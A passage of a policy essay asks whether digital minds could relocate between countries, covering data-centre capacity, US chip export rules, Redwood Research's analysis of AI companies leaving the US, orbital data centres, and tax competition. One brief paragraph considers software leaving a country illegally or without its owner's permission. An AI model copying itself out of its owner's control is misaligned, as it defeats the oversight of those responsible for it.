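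Suppose also that each mind draws one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. A million minds would then need a gigawatt, which would roughly fill the largest AI data centre in the world. The research institute Epoch AI tracks large computing sites using satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, came next with 946. Such estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

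| Minds | Data, at 2 terabytes each | Copying time over one 10-gigabit link | Power, at 1 kilowatt each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 1 kilowatt |
| 1,000 | 2 petabytes | 18.5 days | 1 megawatt |
| 1,000,000 | 2 exabytes | 51 years | 1 gigawatt |

Copying a million different minds over one link would be slow, but with a thousand links it would take under three weeks. If the minds had most of their data in common, the shared part would need to be copied only once.

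Copying a digital mind to another country also leaves the original where it was, whereas sailing a ship away doesn't leave a second ship behind. To complete the move, someone has to stop or delete the original. Until then there are two minds, and one is still within the first state's reach.

Running the copy costs much more than sending it. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion and have 1,531 megawatts for computing when complete, which is about $38,000 for each one-kilowatt mind. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, each mind would pay about $2,000 a month in rent. Electricity would account for only about $55 of that, at the paper's assumed US price of 7.5 cents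 a kilowatt-hour.

A country needs more than cheap power to be a good host for digital minds. HavenCo could house its few servers on an old sea platform, but a large population of minds would need an industrial site full of expensive chips. Minds could use fewer chips if they ran slowly or took turns. They could also be stored using very little power, but they couldn't think or act while in storage.

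### Where the machines are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

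Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres are in China, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported sites together seem to have less computing power than the single site at New Carlisle. They found no major site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

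Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to DeGroft's *These Are Not the Droids You're Looking For (They're Registered in Panama)* (2026).

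The machine, its owner and its user can be in three different countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers often rent remotely. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between the state where a firm has its headquarters and the state where it operates. They find that Swiss firms are active in nine parts of the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. In their view, hosting a firm's headquarters or its operations is not enough on its own to give a government control.

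A small group of digital minds could probably find room in existing data centres. A thousand would need only a megawatt of power. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to the leading AI developers, so other customers make up a large market. A million minds would have to outbid those customers for a huge amount of capacity or wait for someone to build a new site.

### How long a new site takes

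An owner can register a ship in Liberia at once, but a data centre takes years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time from project approval to first operation for a large AI data centre in ten countries. These are the fastest two and three of the slower ones:

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
| --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
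| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates don't include finding a site or getting the early permits, and reaching full capacity takes about another year. Timelines vary widely. OpenAI had the first part of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a smaller data centre there. Epoch AI's range for sites of about a gigawatt is just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

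The main obstacle is usually getting a connection to the electricity grid. Delay is so expensive that some companies install gas turbines to start sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, which is more than it would cost the site if its electricity price doubled.

A friendly government could therefore promise today to host a million digital minds and still need two or three years, and tens of billions of dollars in funding, before they could all run there. The site would also have to be safe. The Emirates came first in the Carnegie ranking, but that ranking did not account for the war with Iran, in which a drone hit an Amazon data centre. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold. In the researchers' scenario of a prolonged war, the Emirates fell to sixth.

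### American chip rules

The most advanced chips depend on American technology, and the United States uses this to control who gets them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export such chips to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Since 2023 it has also required a licence for exports to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this still covers their foreign subsidiaries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Ireland, because the requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, not where the chips are sent.

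The rules on sales still let a Chinese company rent chips in someone else's data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. BIS states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits. Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect three days after filing, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a delay of 90 days.

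The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Singapore fairly freely, but it would apparently lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

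American export law is currently much less strict about copying a digital mind than about moving the chips it runs on. Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the controls that BIS introduced in January 2025 on the weights of closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. But in May 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The rule was written for trained AI models, so it might not have covered an emulation anyway.

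Smugglers evade even the chip rules. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute. One sign of this trade is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

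### Could an American AI company leave?

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers what would happen if a leading American AI company wanted to leave because of strict new rules or political pressure. It assumes that the company wants to be free of American control, so it would have to take its chips, staff, money and software with it. Redwood Research argues that the president could stop this without asking Congress.

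US export law would restrict moving the chips. The president can change the list of controlled goods, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. The company's spending abroad would be subject to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The company would almost certainly have such transactions, because it would have to deal with foreign landlords, suppliers or banks. People who broke either law could go to prison.

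A leading AI company could not move abroad unnoticed. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan, and the company would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time.

The staff could still leave with their own savings and start again, a strategy Redwood Research calls "cut losses and escape". They would need new chips, but chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. Major international banks would refuse its business to protect their own access to the United States. Redwood Research concludes that the company would fall behind its rivals unless it already had an enormous lead, and that AI companies therefore can't gain leverage by threatening to leave.

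The location of computing hardware supports this argument, and BIS's November rule shows how quickly the executive branch can act. But other parts of the argument are less well supported.

It is unclear whether taking the software out of the United States would be illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security is not enforcing its rule on model weights, so the president would have to revive it or use emergency powers. The emergency powers law exempts "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The exemption doesn't cover exports already controlled for national security, so the government would probably have to issue a new export rule before using the emergency powers. Courts might also doubt that a company fleeing American politics is a threat from abroad. Redwood Research expects them to interpret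 such threats broadly, and argues that the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't apply because tariffs are taxes, not outright restrictions.

The argument also relies on a forecast that the president would want to stop the company. Washington has sometimes loosened its export controls. Since January 2026, it has considered some chip sales to China case by case, with conditions that include checks on customers and remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Redwood Research replies that American companies profit from chip sales, whereas the country would gain little from losing an AI company. It also points out that the United States has pressured even close allies over chip exports and sanctions.

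A slow departure would be harder to stop. A company could put each new data centre abroad and let the American share of its compute shrink, leaving the president no single dramatic step to block. A Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but it has been rescinded. Redwood Research thinks a gradual move would still provoke a strong reaction, though it concedes that it has no good figures for where each company's compute is.

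The biggest limitation of Redwood Research's analysis for digital minds is that it is about companies that want to stay at the forefront of AI. A few thousand minds that only wanted to live under another country's laws would not have to keep up with OpenAI. They would need a few megawatts, chips already abroad and enough income to pay the rent. American controls might not stop them, or even apply to them. But a million minds would face many of the same obstacles as a large company.

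A large group of digital minds could try to avoid the American supply chain by moving to China, but China has little capacity to spare. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Asking cloud providers to check their customers

Governments could also regulate the companies that rent out compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep their machines secure, record who uses them, verify what large customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities.

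A compute provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used from its billing records and the behaviour of its hardware, and can probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. It can do this without reading the customer's data, but it usually needs access to the customer's code and data to verify finer details, such as what data went into the training.

With these methods, a provider would probably see digital minds as it sees any other customer running software. But it could ask who was paying, and a mind without legal standing could not sign the contract itself. A person or a company would have to sign. Delaware and Argentina are considering allowing companies managed by AI agents, and such a company might eventually be able to do this.

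Heim and colleagues aimed their proposal at the largest AI projects, so a small group of minds might never be checked. They also warn that AI work may move to less strict countries unless many governments adopt the scheme together. For now, the market is concentrated enough that rules for five American companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. They built their case study on an American order that would have made providers identify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. BIS's November rule revives part of the idea, since a data centre can't comply without knowing who its customers' parent companies are.

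### Registering a computer in orbit

A data centre in orbit would come closest to a ship under a chosen flag. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. No state can claim territory in space, so the data centre wouldn't also come under the law of each country it passed over.

von der Dunk (2012), in *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?*, warned that private space companies might look for cheap flags as shipowners had. DeGroft describes how this could work in patent law. Under a 1990 American law, using an invention on a satellite under American jurisdiction counts as using it in the United States, but satellites on a foreign register are exempt. An American company could therefore register a satellite in Luxembourg and carry out a patented method on it without infringing the patent.

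American courts might disregard a satellite's registration, as they have with some ships. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), the maker of the BlackBerry routed emails through a server in Canada. An appeals court held that BlackBerry customers had still used the patented system in the United States, because that was where they controlled it and benefited from it. The court did not extend this reasoning to patented methods, where every step has to take place in the country. The reasoning has not yet been tested on a satellite.

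A satellite's flag is also harder to choose than a ship's. Only a "launching state" may register a satellite, which means a state that launches it, arranges the launch or provides the launch site. The owner has to settle this before launch and cannot easily switch later to a state that had no part in the launch. Launching states must pay for any damage their satellites cause on the ground, and for damage in space if they were at fault. The Outer Space Treaty also requires states to authorise and supervise their private operators.

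Liability for satellites gives a state a reason not to sell its flag cheaply. Ship registers mostly lack that reason, since Liberia does not pay when a Liberian-flagged tanker spills oil. But the liability rules probably cover only physical damage, such as damage from collisions and falling debris, so the state of registry would be unlikely to owe anything under them if software on a satellite defrauded someone.

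Some companies plan to put computing in orbit on a large scale and have begun to ask for permission. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission to launch up to one million satellites as data centres, according to Power Magazine's *Solar Power Satellites and Orbital Data Centers*. Starcloud has filed for 88,000, and Google is exploring the idea. SpaceX and Starcloud both applied to an American regulator, so neither seems to be looking for a flag of convenience.

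Lawyers disagree about how much protection an orbital data centre would have. In Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe proposes that the law of the country where a satellite is registered should govern the data on board as well as the hardware. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where signals enter or leave, much as customs rules apply at a port. Yaffe is an executive at Aetherflux, a space company that would benefit from the rule.

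In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma fears that orbital computers will become "Legal Ghost Ships" because no court can seize or inspect them. Even without access to the computers, courts can reach the operator, as they can with offshore servers, and its ground stations. In 2023, for example, DISH, a television company, paid the Federal Communications Commission a $150,000 penalty for failing to dispose of an old satellite properly. An orbital data centre would also need chips, a launch and customers, and governments can restrict all three.

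### Who makes the move

Today, only an owner can lawfully move a digital mind, and the owner can do so without its agreement or even its knowledge. The owner has to comply with export rules and find a data centre, but doesn't have to consider which country's law would be better for the mind.

If software left a country illegally or without its owner's permission, the owner and that country's government would have reason to pursue it, and few respectable hosts would knowingly accept it.

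A lawful move by a digital mind with its own rights would raise questions that no state has had to answer. The mind would need a contract for compute, a way to pay for it and a host state willing to accept it. The state it was leaving would have to decide whether to treat the move as a data export or as emigration. Human rights treaties let people leave any country, including their own, with limited exceptions such as national security. If the state required an export licence for the mind's data, the mind would need official permission to leave, as people do where exit visas are required.

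The two states would also have to agree on what happens to the original. If the first state kept it running, the mind would be running in both countries, and each state could claim to have the real one.

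## Would moving help a fast mind that faces slow law?

If two states disagreed about which copy of a digital mind was the real one, their officials would settle the matter at human speed, though the mind might think much faster. The economist Robin Hanson works out the consequences in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy where emulations, or "ems", do most of the work.

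The scenario assumes that engineers can scan a brain, run it on a computer at different speeds and copy it, but don't understand it well enough to redesign it. It takes markets to be competitive and lightly regulated. Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks less plausible, since AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the arithmetic of speed still applies to any mind that runs faster on better hardware.

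Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent overall. The reviewer found the level of detail odd for such an uncertain forecast. Hanson cited a list from 1900 as one example of successful prediction, but the reviewer judged only eight of its 28 items even somewhat correct.

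### Why a mind would run fast

A mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but roughly the same memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. If computing power is the main expense, cost rises in proportion to speed. Hanson thinks this is probably true up to at least a million times human speed.

Suppose a mind at human speed uses one kilowatt and pays $2,000 a month in rent, as in the earlier example. At 1,000 times that speed, it would use a megawatt and pay $2 million a month. It would do 1,000 months of thinking in that month, so each thought would cost the same. But the largest data centre in the world would have room for only about a thousand such minds, compared with a million at human speed.

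Speed is useful when one mind has to keep track of many things. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, imagines a firm of 341 employees in which each boss has four subordinates. One emulated mind running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers, who would otherwise spend much of their time meeting with one another.

In a talk with the same title as the book, Hanson guesses that the typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. He weighs the risk that a slower em's job would change before its career is over against the difficulty a faster em would have working with others who aren't close by.

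### What a thousandfold speed-up does to time

Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up. The table applies this to a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human one.

| Event | Clock time | Subjective time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal from New York to London and back by cable | 60 milliseconds | 1 minute |
| Sending 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit link | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
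| Delaware's one-hour filing service | 1 hour | 42 days |
| Delaware's passage of Senate Bill 21 | About 5 weeks | About 96 years |
| A two-year legislative process | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Kholkar Ganpat's lawsuit, up to the appeal ruling on which law applied | 5 years 5 months | About 5,400 years |

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall would actually take about 75 subjective minutes.

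Moving abroad helps much less against slow law than against a strict rule, because legislatures and courts everywhere work at human speed. A mind that moves can escape a strict rule on arrival, because the other state's law is already in force.

Some states pass laws faster than others, and a fast mind would gain more than a person would by moving to one of them. Moving from a state that takes two years to pass a law to one that takes five weeks would save it about 1,900 subjective years. But it would still wait 96 subjective years, and Hanson expects an em's whole career to last perhaps a century.

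The economy in Hanson's scenario doubles about every month. Over a two-year legislative process, it would double 24 times and become almost 17 million times larger. Hanson suggests the whole era might last only a year or two, so a bill introduced at the start might become law after the era had ended.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same mismatch from the human side, using a thought experiment in which people live through the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. If the gap were a thousandfold, they would be awake for one minute a day.

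Unlike a person, a digital mind can pause. If it went into storage for two years, it would experience no wait. Slowing to human speed instead would cut its rent over those two years from $48 million to $48,000. Either option would suit a mind that needed only the decision and could do without an income until then. A mind with a job would fall behind competitors that kept running and gained 2,000 years of experience. Pausing also wouldn't help a mind that wants a court to stop its owner from mistreating it, if the owner controls when it runs.

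### Signal delay and dense cities

Fast minds that work together also have to be near each other. Human reaction time is about a tenth of a second, so two people in a shared virtual room don't notice the distance between them if signals make the round trip faster than that. For a faster mind, a tenth of a subjective second is a shorter time on the clock. The greatest distance for a natural meeting is therefore:

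distance = (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) ÷ (2 × speed-up), or about 15,000 km ÷ speed-up

This agrees with the figures in Hanson's 2012 talk: about 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 15 kilometres, or 10 kilometres through optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower.

Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few large, very dense cities. Traffic would not limit their growth as it limits human cities, because ems could meet by exchanging signals without moving their hardware. The buildings would be tallest at the centre, and cooling pipes would take up about half of each city's volume. Faster ems would generally be near the centre, though the very fastest would often be at the edges.

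A mind that left such a city for a friendlier state would lose much of the working life it had in the city. If it moved from New York to London, it would wait a subjective minute for every reply from its old colleagues. They could exchange reports, but conversation would be painfully slow. A whole team could move together and keep its own meetings, but it would be far from its customers and suppliers. Moving an entire city would require a new site, which would take years to build at today's pace, though Hanson expects em cities to be built much faster, from modular parts.

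Minds that work alone, or at human speed, could live almost anywhere on Earth. The minds most hampered by slow law would therefore probably lose the most by leaving. A border city such as Basel would be an exception. Data centres a few kilometres apart there could be in Switzerland, France and Germany, so fast minds could come under different laws and still be close enough to work together.

### Speed as something states sell

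States already charge for quick decisions. The Delaware Division of Corporations charges $50 to $100 for next-day filing and $1,000 for one-hour service. The state's code, as reproduced in Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), allows a charge of up to $7,500 for a decision within 30 minutes. Cutting the wait from an hour to 30 minutes can therefore multiply the fee by 7.5, whereas doubling a mind's speed only about doubles its computing bill.

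Liberia's ship register promises instant registration, and the West Virginia Secretary of State's *Expedite Service* offers one-hour company filings for $500, half Delaware's price. Companies can buy the same speed for less in West Virginia, so Delaware's popularity must mainly have other causes.

Human offices also close. Delaware accepts one-hour requests only until 9 p.m. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Division closed at 11:30 a.m. for an event honouring its employees and reopened at 8 a.m. on Monday. A mind running 1,000 times faster than the Division's clerks would have experienced that closure as almost eight years.

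Courts can also act quickly. In July 2024 Nano Dimension agreed to buy Desktop Metal, another 3D-printing company. Desktop Metal sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 16 December, alleging that Nano was not doing enough to complete the deal. On 30 December the court agreed to an expedited trial, according to Digital Engineering 24/7 (2025). Desktop Metal announced that the trial would take place on 11 and 12 March 2025, and it ended on the 12th (*Will Nano Dimension Be Forced to Buy Desktop Metal*, 2025).

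The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against Nano in *Desktop Metal, Inc. v. Nano Dimension Ltd* (2025) on 24 March, five days after the final submissions and 98 days after the case was filed. According to Fabbaloo's *Desktop Metal Wins Lawsuit Against Nano Dimension, Merger Now Court-Mandated* (2025), Nano had 48 hours to sign a national security agreement with the US government, the last condition for the merger. Ninety-eight days is very quick for a corporate trial, but it would be 268 years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed.

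A judge has to agree that a case is urgent before expediting the trial, so nobody can simply buy an expedited trial. Law360's *Paramount-Warner Bros. Investor Loses Bid To Expedite Suit* reports that the Court of Chancery refused to expedite a shareholder's challenge to a planned $110 billion takeover because the investor had not given a good enough reason. A fast mind could argue that each month of delay amounts to 83 years for it. But if judges accepted that argument, every fast mind's case would be urgent, and fast minds would still have to wait in line.

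### Decisions by software and private arbitrators

A state could decide some matters much faster by leaving them to software. If an automated register like Próspera's answered in one second, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as about 17 minutes. This works for questions that a computer can check, such as whether a company's name is available. Judging whether directors acted in good faith is harder to automate, as the dispute over Cloudflare's founders shows.

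Private arbitration could handle some of the harder questions. Parties to a contract can agree to have an arbitrator decide their disputes, and a 1958 treaty requires courts in most countries to enforce the decision, with limited exceptions. If the arbitrator were as fast as the parties, a case that took 98 subjective days would be over in less than two and a half hours. If it spent a subjective week on each opinion, it could write 42 opinions, as many as the Texas Business Court issued in its first year, in about seven hours. Some countries require arbitrators to be human, so they would have to change their law first.

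Hanson also describes a way to judge secret evidence. Copies of two ems go into a sealed computer, or "safe". One copy shows its secrets to the other, which answers yes or no, and the safe releases only that answer. An arbitrator could use this to check a trade secret without revealing it, although someone would have to decide what to do with the copies afterwards.

Other parts of the legal system would stay slow. Arbitration binds only those who agreed to it, so someone defrauded by a stranger would still need a court. Appeals can also take time to begin. Law360's *Empery Digital Loses Bid To Appeal Proxy Fight Ruling In Del* reports that the Court of Chancery refused to let a company immediately appeal an order to put an activist investor's candidates on the ballot. A state could also set up a fast appeal panel, but human judges could read only a small sample of its decisions. Only the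 human legislature could change bad rules, and fast tribunals would keep applying them until it did.

The speed of enforcement would vary. A data centre could cut off a mind's computing power in seconds, but police would need hours or days to seize a machine or arrest its owner. Fast enforcement would be dangerous without fast appeals. If a host wrongly switched off a mind and a human court took 98 days to correct the mistake, the mind's colleagues would have lived through 268 years in the meantime.

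### Fewer rules instead of faster decisions

Moving could help a fast mind if the new state required fewer decisions, even if it made them no faster. Under Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies, a committee would normally have 30 days to consider an application, or 82 subjective years for the fast mind. A state that required no approval would eliminate that wait. Common Good's *From Progressivism to Paralysis* blames the slowness of modern government on this kind of requirement, including detailed rules and mandatory procedures before approval.

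A mind might therefore move to a lenient state just to avoid the delay, even if it had no objection to the stricter rules at home. The government it left would find it hard to tell whether the delay or the rules had caused the move, and might weaken a rule when it only needed to apply it faster.

A lenient state is less useful to a mind that needs protection. Hanson expects most ems to fear that someone will steal a copy of them and torture it, enslave it or extract its secrets. In a state with no law against this, the victim would have no legal claim. HavenCo's founders had a similar problem on Sealand.

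*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that courts should adapt general rules case by case, rather than legislatures passing new statutes to keep up with technology. A general ban on theft could cover a new way of stealing minds without new legislation. But a judge would still have to decide each new question, and a body of precedent would take far longer to develop, in the fast mind's subjective time, than a single statute.

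A state could also keep its rules strict but let a mind start work as soon as it filed a notice, without waiting for approval, provided that it had insurance and paid for any harm it caused. The mind could then cause harm before any human had read the notice. If it filed at 5 p.m. and an inspector arrived at 9 the next morning, it would have had almost two subjective years to act.

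## If digital minds could move, would states compete for them, and who would gain?

A fast mind might leave a state because its officials are slow, but another state would have to take it in. The host state could tax the mind's earnings or charge it a fee, so mobile minds could bring in revenue, as ships do for Liberia and companies do for Delaware. Economists have a simple model of how states behave when the people they tax can go elsewhere.

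### Two states and a mobile tax base

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, studied a large and a small country whose residents can shop across the border to pay less tax. Agrawal (2023), in *Limits to Competition*, explains that the same reasoning applies to profits, capital or migrants, as long as moving costs something. The example below extends it to digital minds, which is an inference.

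Suppose a large state hosts a million minds and a small state hosts a fraction *s* of that number. The large state charges each mind *T* dollars a month and the small state charges *t*. Some minds could move for almost nothing, others would have to pay as much as *d*, and the rest are spread evenly in between. (One-off moving costs count here as a monthly amount over the length of the stay.) A mind leaves the large state if it would save more than the move costs, so the share that leaves is (T − t) ÷ d. In millions of dollars a month, the two states collect:

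large state's revenue = T × (1 − (T − t) ÷ d)

small state's revenue = t × (s + (T − t) ÷ d)

Each government wants as much revenue as possible and takes the other's charge as given. If the large state raises its charge, it earns more from the minds that stay but loses others. Setting the derivative of its revenue to zero gives its best charge, T = (d + t) ÷ 2. The same step for the small state gives t = (ds + T) ÷ 2. Both conditions hold at only one pair of charges:

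T = d(2 + s) ÷ 3 and t = d(1 + 2s) ÷ 3

If moving costs up to $30 and the small state has a tenth of the large one's population, the large state charges $21 and the small one $12. The $9 difference leads 30 per cent of the large state's minds to move. The small state charges less because a cut reduces what it earns from only 100,000 minds of its own but attracts newcomers from a population ten times larger.

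The table compares this with a world where nobody can move. It assumes a mind would pay at most $40 a month for a place to run, so a state whose minds could not leave would charge the full $40.

| Moving cost | Large state charges | Small state charges | Share of large state's minds that leave | Large state's monthly revenue | Small state's monthly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving impossible | $40 | $40 | None | $40 million | $4 million |
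| Up to $30 | $21 | $12 | 30% | $14.7 million | $4.8 million |
| Up to $15 | $10.50 | $6 | 30% | $7.35 million | $2.4 million |

The minds gain the most from being able to move. When moving costs up to $30, they are about $23 million a month better off in total, after paying for their moves. Most of that goes to minds that never leave, because the threat of departure lowers their charges too. The large state loses heavily. The small state gains a little as moving starts to get cheaper, but once moving is cheap enough, it earns less than when nobody could move.

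Halving the moving cost halves both charges, but 30 per cent of minds still leave. Two states of equal size would each charge $30 and lose nobody. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of competition. Delaware, for example, rewrote its rules on controlling shareholders when only a handful of large companies had left.

### Where hosting differs from the model

The small state in the example adds 300,000 minds to its original 100,000, so it needs four times as much compute. In the model, this capacity is available at once, but a large data centre takes years to build. If the small state had room for only 50,000 more minds, it could fill its machines by charging $19.50 against the large state's $21, so it would have no reason to cut its charge to $12. Scarce compute therefore keeps charges high, at least until someone builds more.

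Costs also differ between countries, and *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025) extends the model to allow for this. If electricity and chips cost $6 more per mind in the small state, it would lower its charge to $10 and the large state would raise its own to $23. About 23 per cent of the large state's minds would still move. If they cost $18 more, no pair of charges would be stable, because one government or the other would always want to change its charge.

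Evidence for the prediction that larger states charge more is mixed. In *Bigger Countries with Probably Lower Commodity Taxes*, Liu and Madden (2007) give petrol taxes as an example. Tax made up 59.9 per cent of the price in Luxembourg, compared with 70.6 per cent in Belgium and 76.4 per cent in France, as predicted. But the Netherlands taxed petrol about 5 per cent more heavily than Germany, which has five times as many people. Liu and Madden show that the larger country may set the lower tax if countries differ in area as well as population density.

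Cheaper movement may not lower every state's charges either. *Sales Taxation, Spatial Agglomeration, and the Internet* adds shopping centres and online sellers to this kind of model. When online shopping becomes cheaper, small places raise their tax rates and collect more, while large places with shopping centres lose revenue. Hanson's dense cities of fast minds might resemble the shopping centres. A state with such a city could charge a lot for access, but would lose that advantage if minds could work well at a distance.

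The model also assumes that states differ only in price. A mind might pay more to live under reliable courts, as many companies pay Delaware far more than Nevada would charge them. Neither HavenCo's customers nor its founders had that protection on Sealand.

The biggest omission is harm to others. A government that cuts a tax gives up revenue, which is why the small state in the example stops at $12. But a government that drops a rule protecting digital minds, or protecting people from them, may lose no revenue. If nobody with political power objects, it has little reason to stop. Competition could therefore weaken protections further than it lowers taxes.

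### Bids for data centres

States already compete for the companies that build and use data centres. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will give companies more freedom to choose where they operate. A company's managers and staff may not want to move, but if AI agents do more of its work, a larger share of its labour can switch between data centres. The company can then give more weight to the supply of compute, the price of electricity and the rules in each place. The essay predicts that European countries will find this competition difficult, but considers their problems fixable.

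Inference Magazine also notes that companies would still have reasons to stay where they are, since a laboratory needs its equipment and people who know how to use it, and most companies want access to major markets. The essay goes too far when it says that a race to the bottom follows wherever companies have a lot of choice. The largest ship registers kept fairly good safety records, and the studies of Delaware don't settle whether its law got better or worse.

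Argentina is competing for investment with tax cuts and legal guarantees. Its 2024 investment scheme, RIGI (its Spanish initials), lowers the tax on profits from projects of at least $200 million to 25 per cent, guarantees their tax and currency rules for 30 years and lets investors take disputes to international arbitration. In October 2025 OpenAI and an energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre project in Argentina worth up to $25 billion. President Milei's government has since promoted a "Super RIGI" that would also cover data centres.

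Other governments make similar offers. In February 2026 India announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services to the rest of the world. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American state, gave up about $928 million in the year to June 2023 by exempting their equipment from sales tax.

A 30-year guarantee is valuable because a data centre can't leave. Before construction, the investor can make countries compete for the project. Afterwards the government could raise taxes, and the owner would have to pay or abandon most of the investment. The owner of software running in the building has a stronger position, because the software can be copied to another data centre if there is room. States might therefore compete first for data centres and then for digital minds to run in them. A country that had subsidised a half-empty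 data centre would be especially keen to attract digital minds.

None of these schemes offers anything to a digital mind. They reward whoever pays for the building, and the states offering them do not compete on how the law treats the software inside.

### Rules that follow the customer

A state can limit this competition by regulating what companies sell on its territory, as the EU does with its AI Act. The Act covers foreign companies partly to prevent circumvention, according to its preamble. According to Yew and colleagues, some foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone to deal with. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue.

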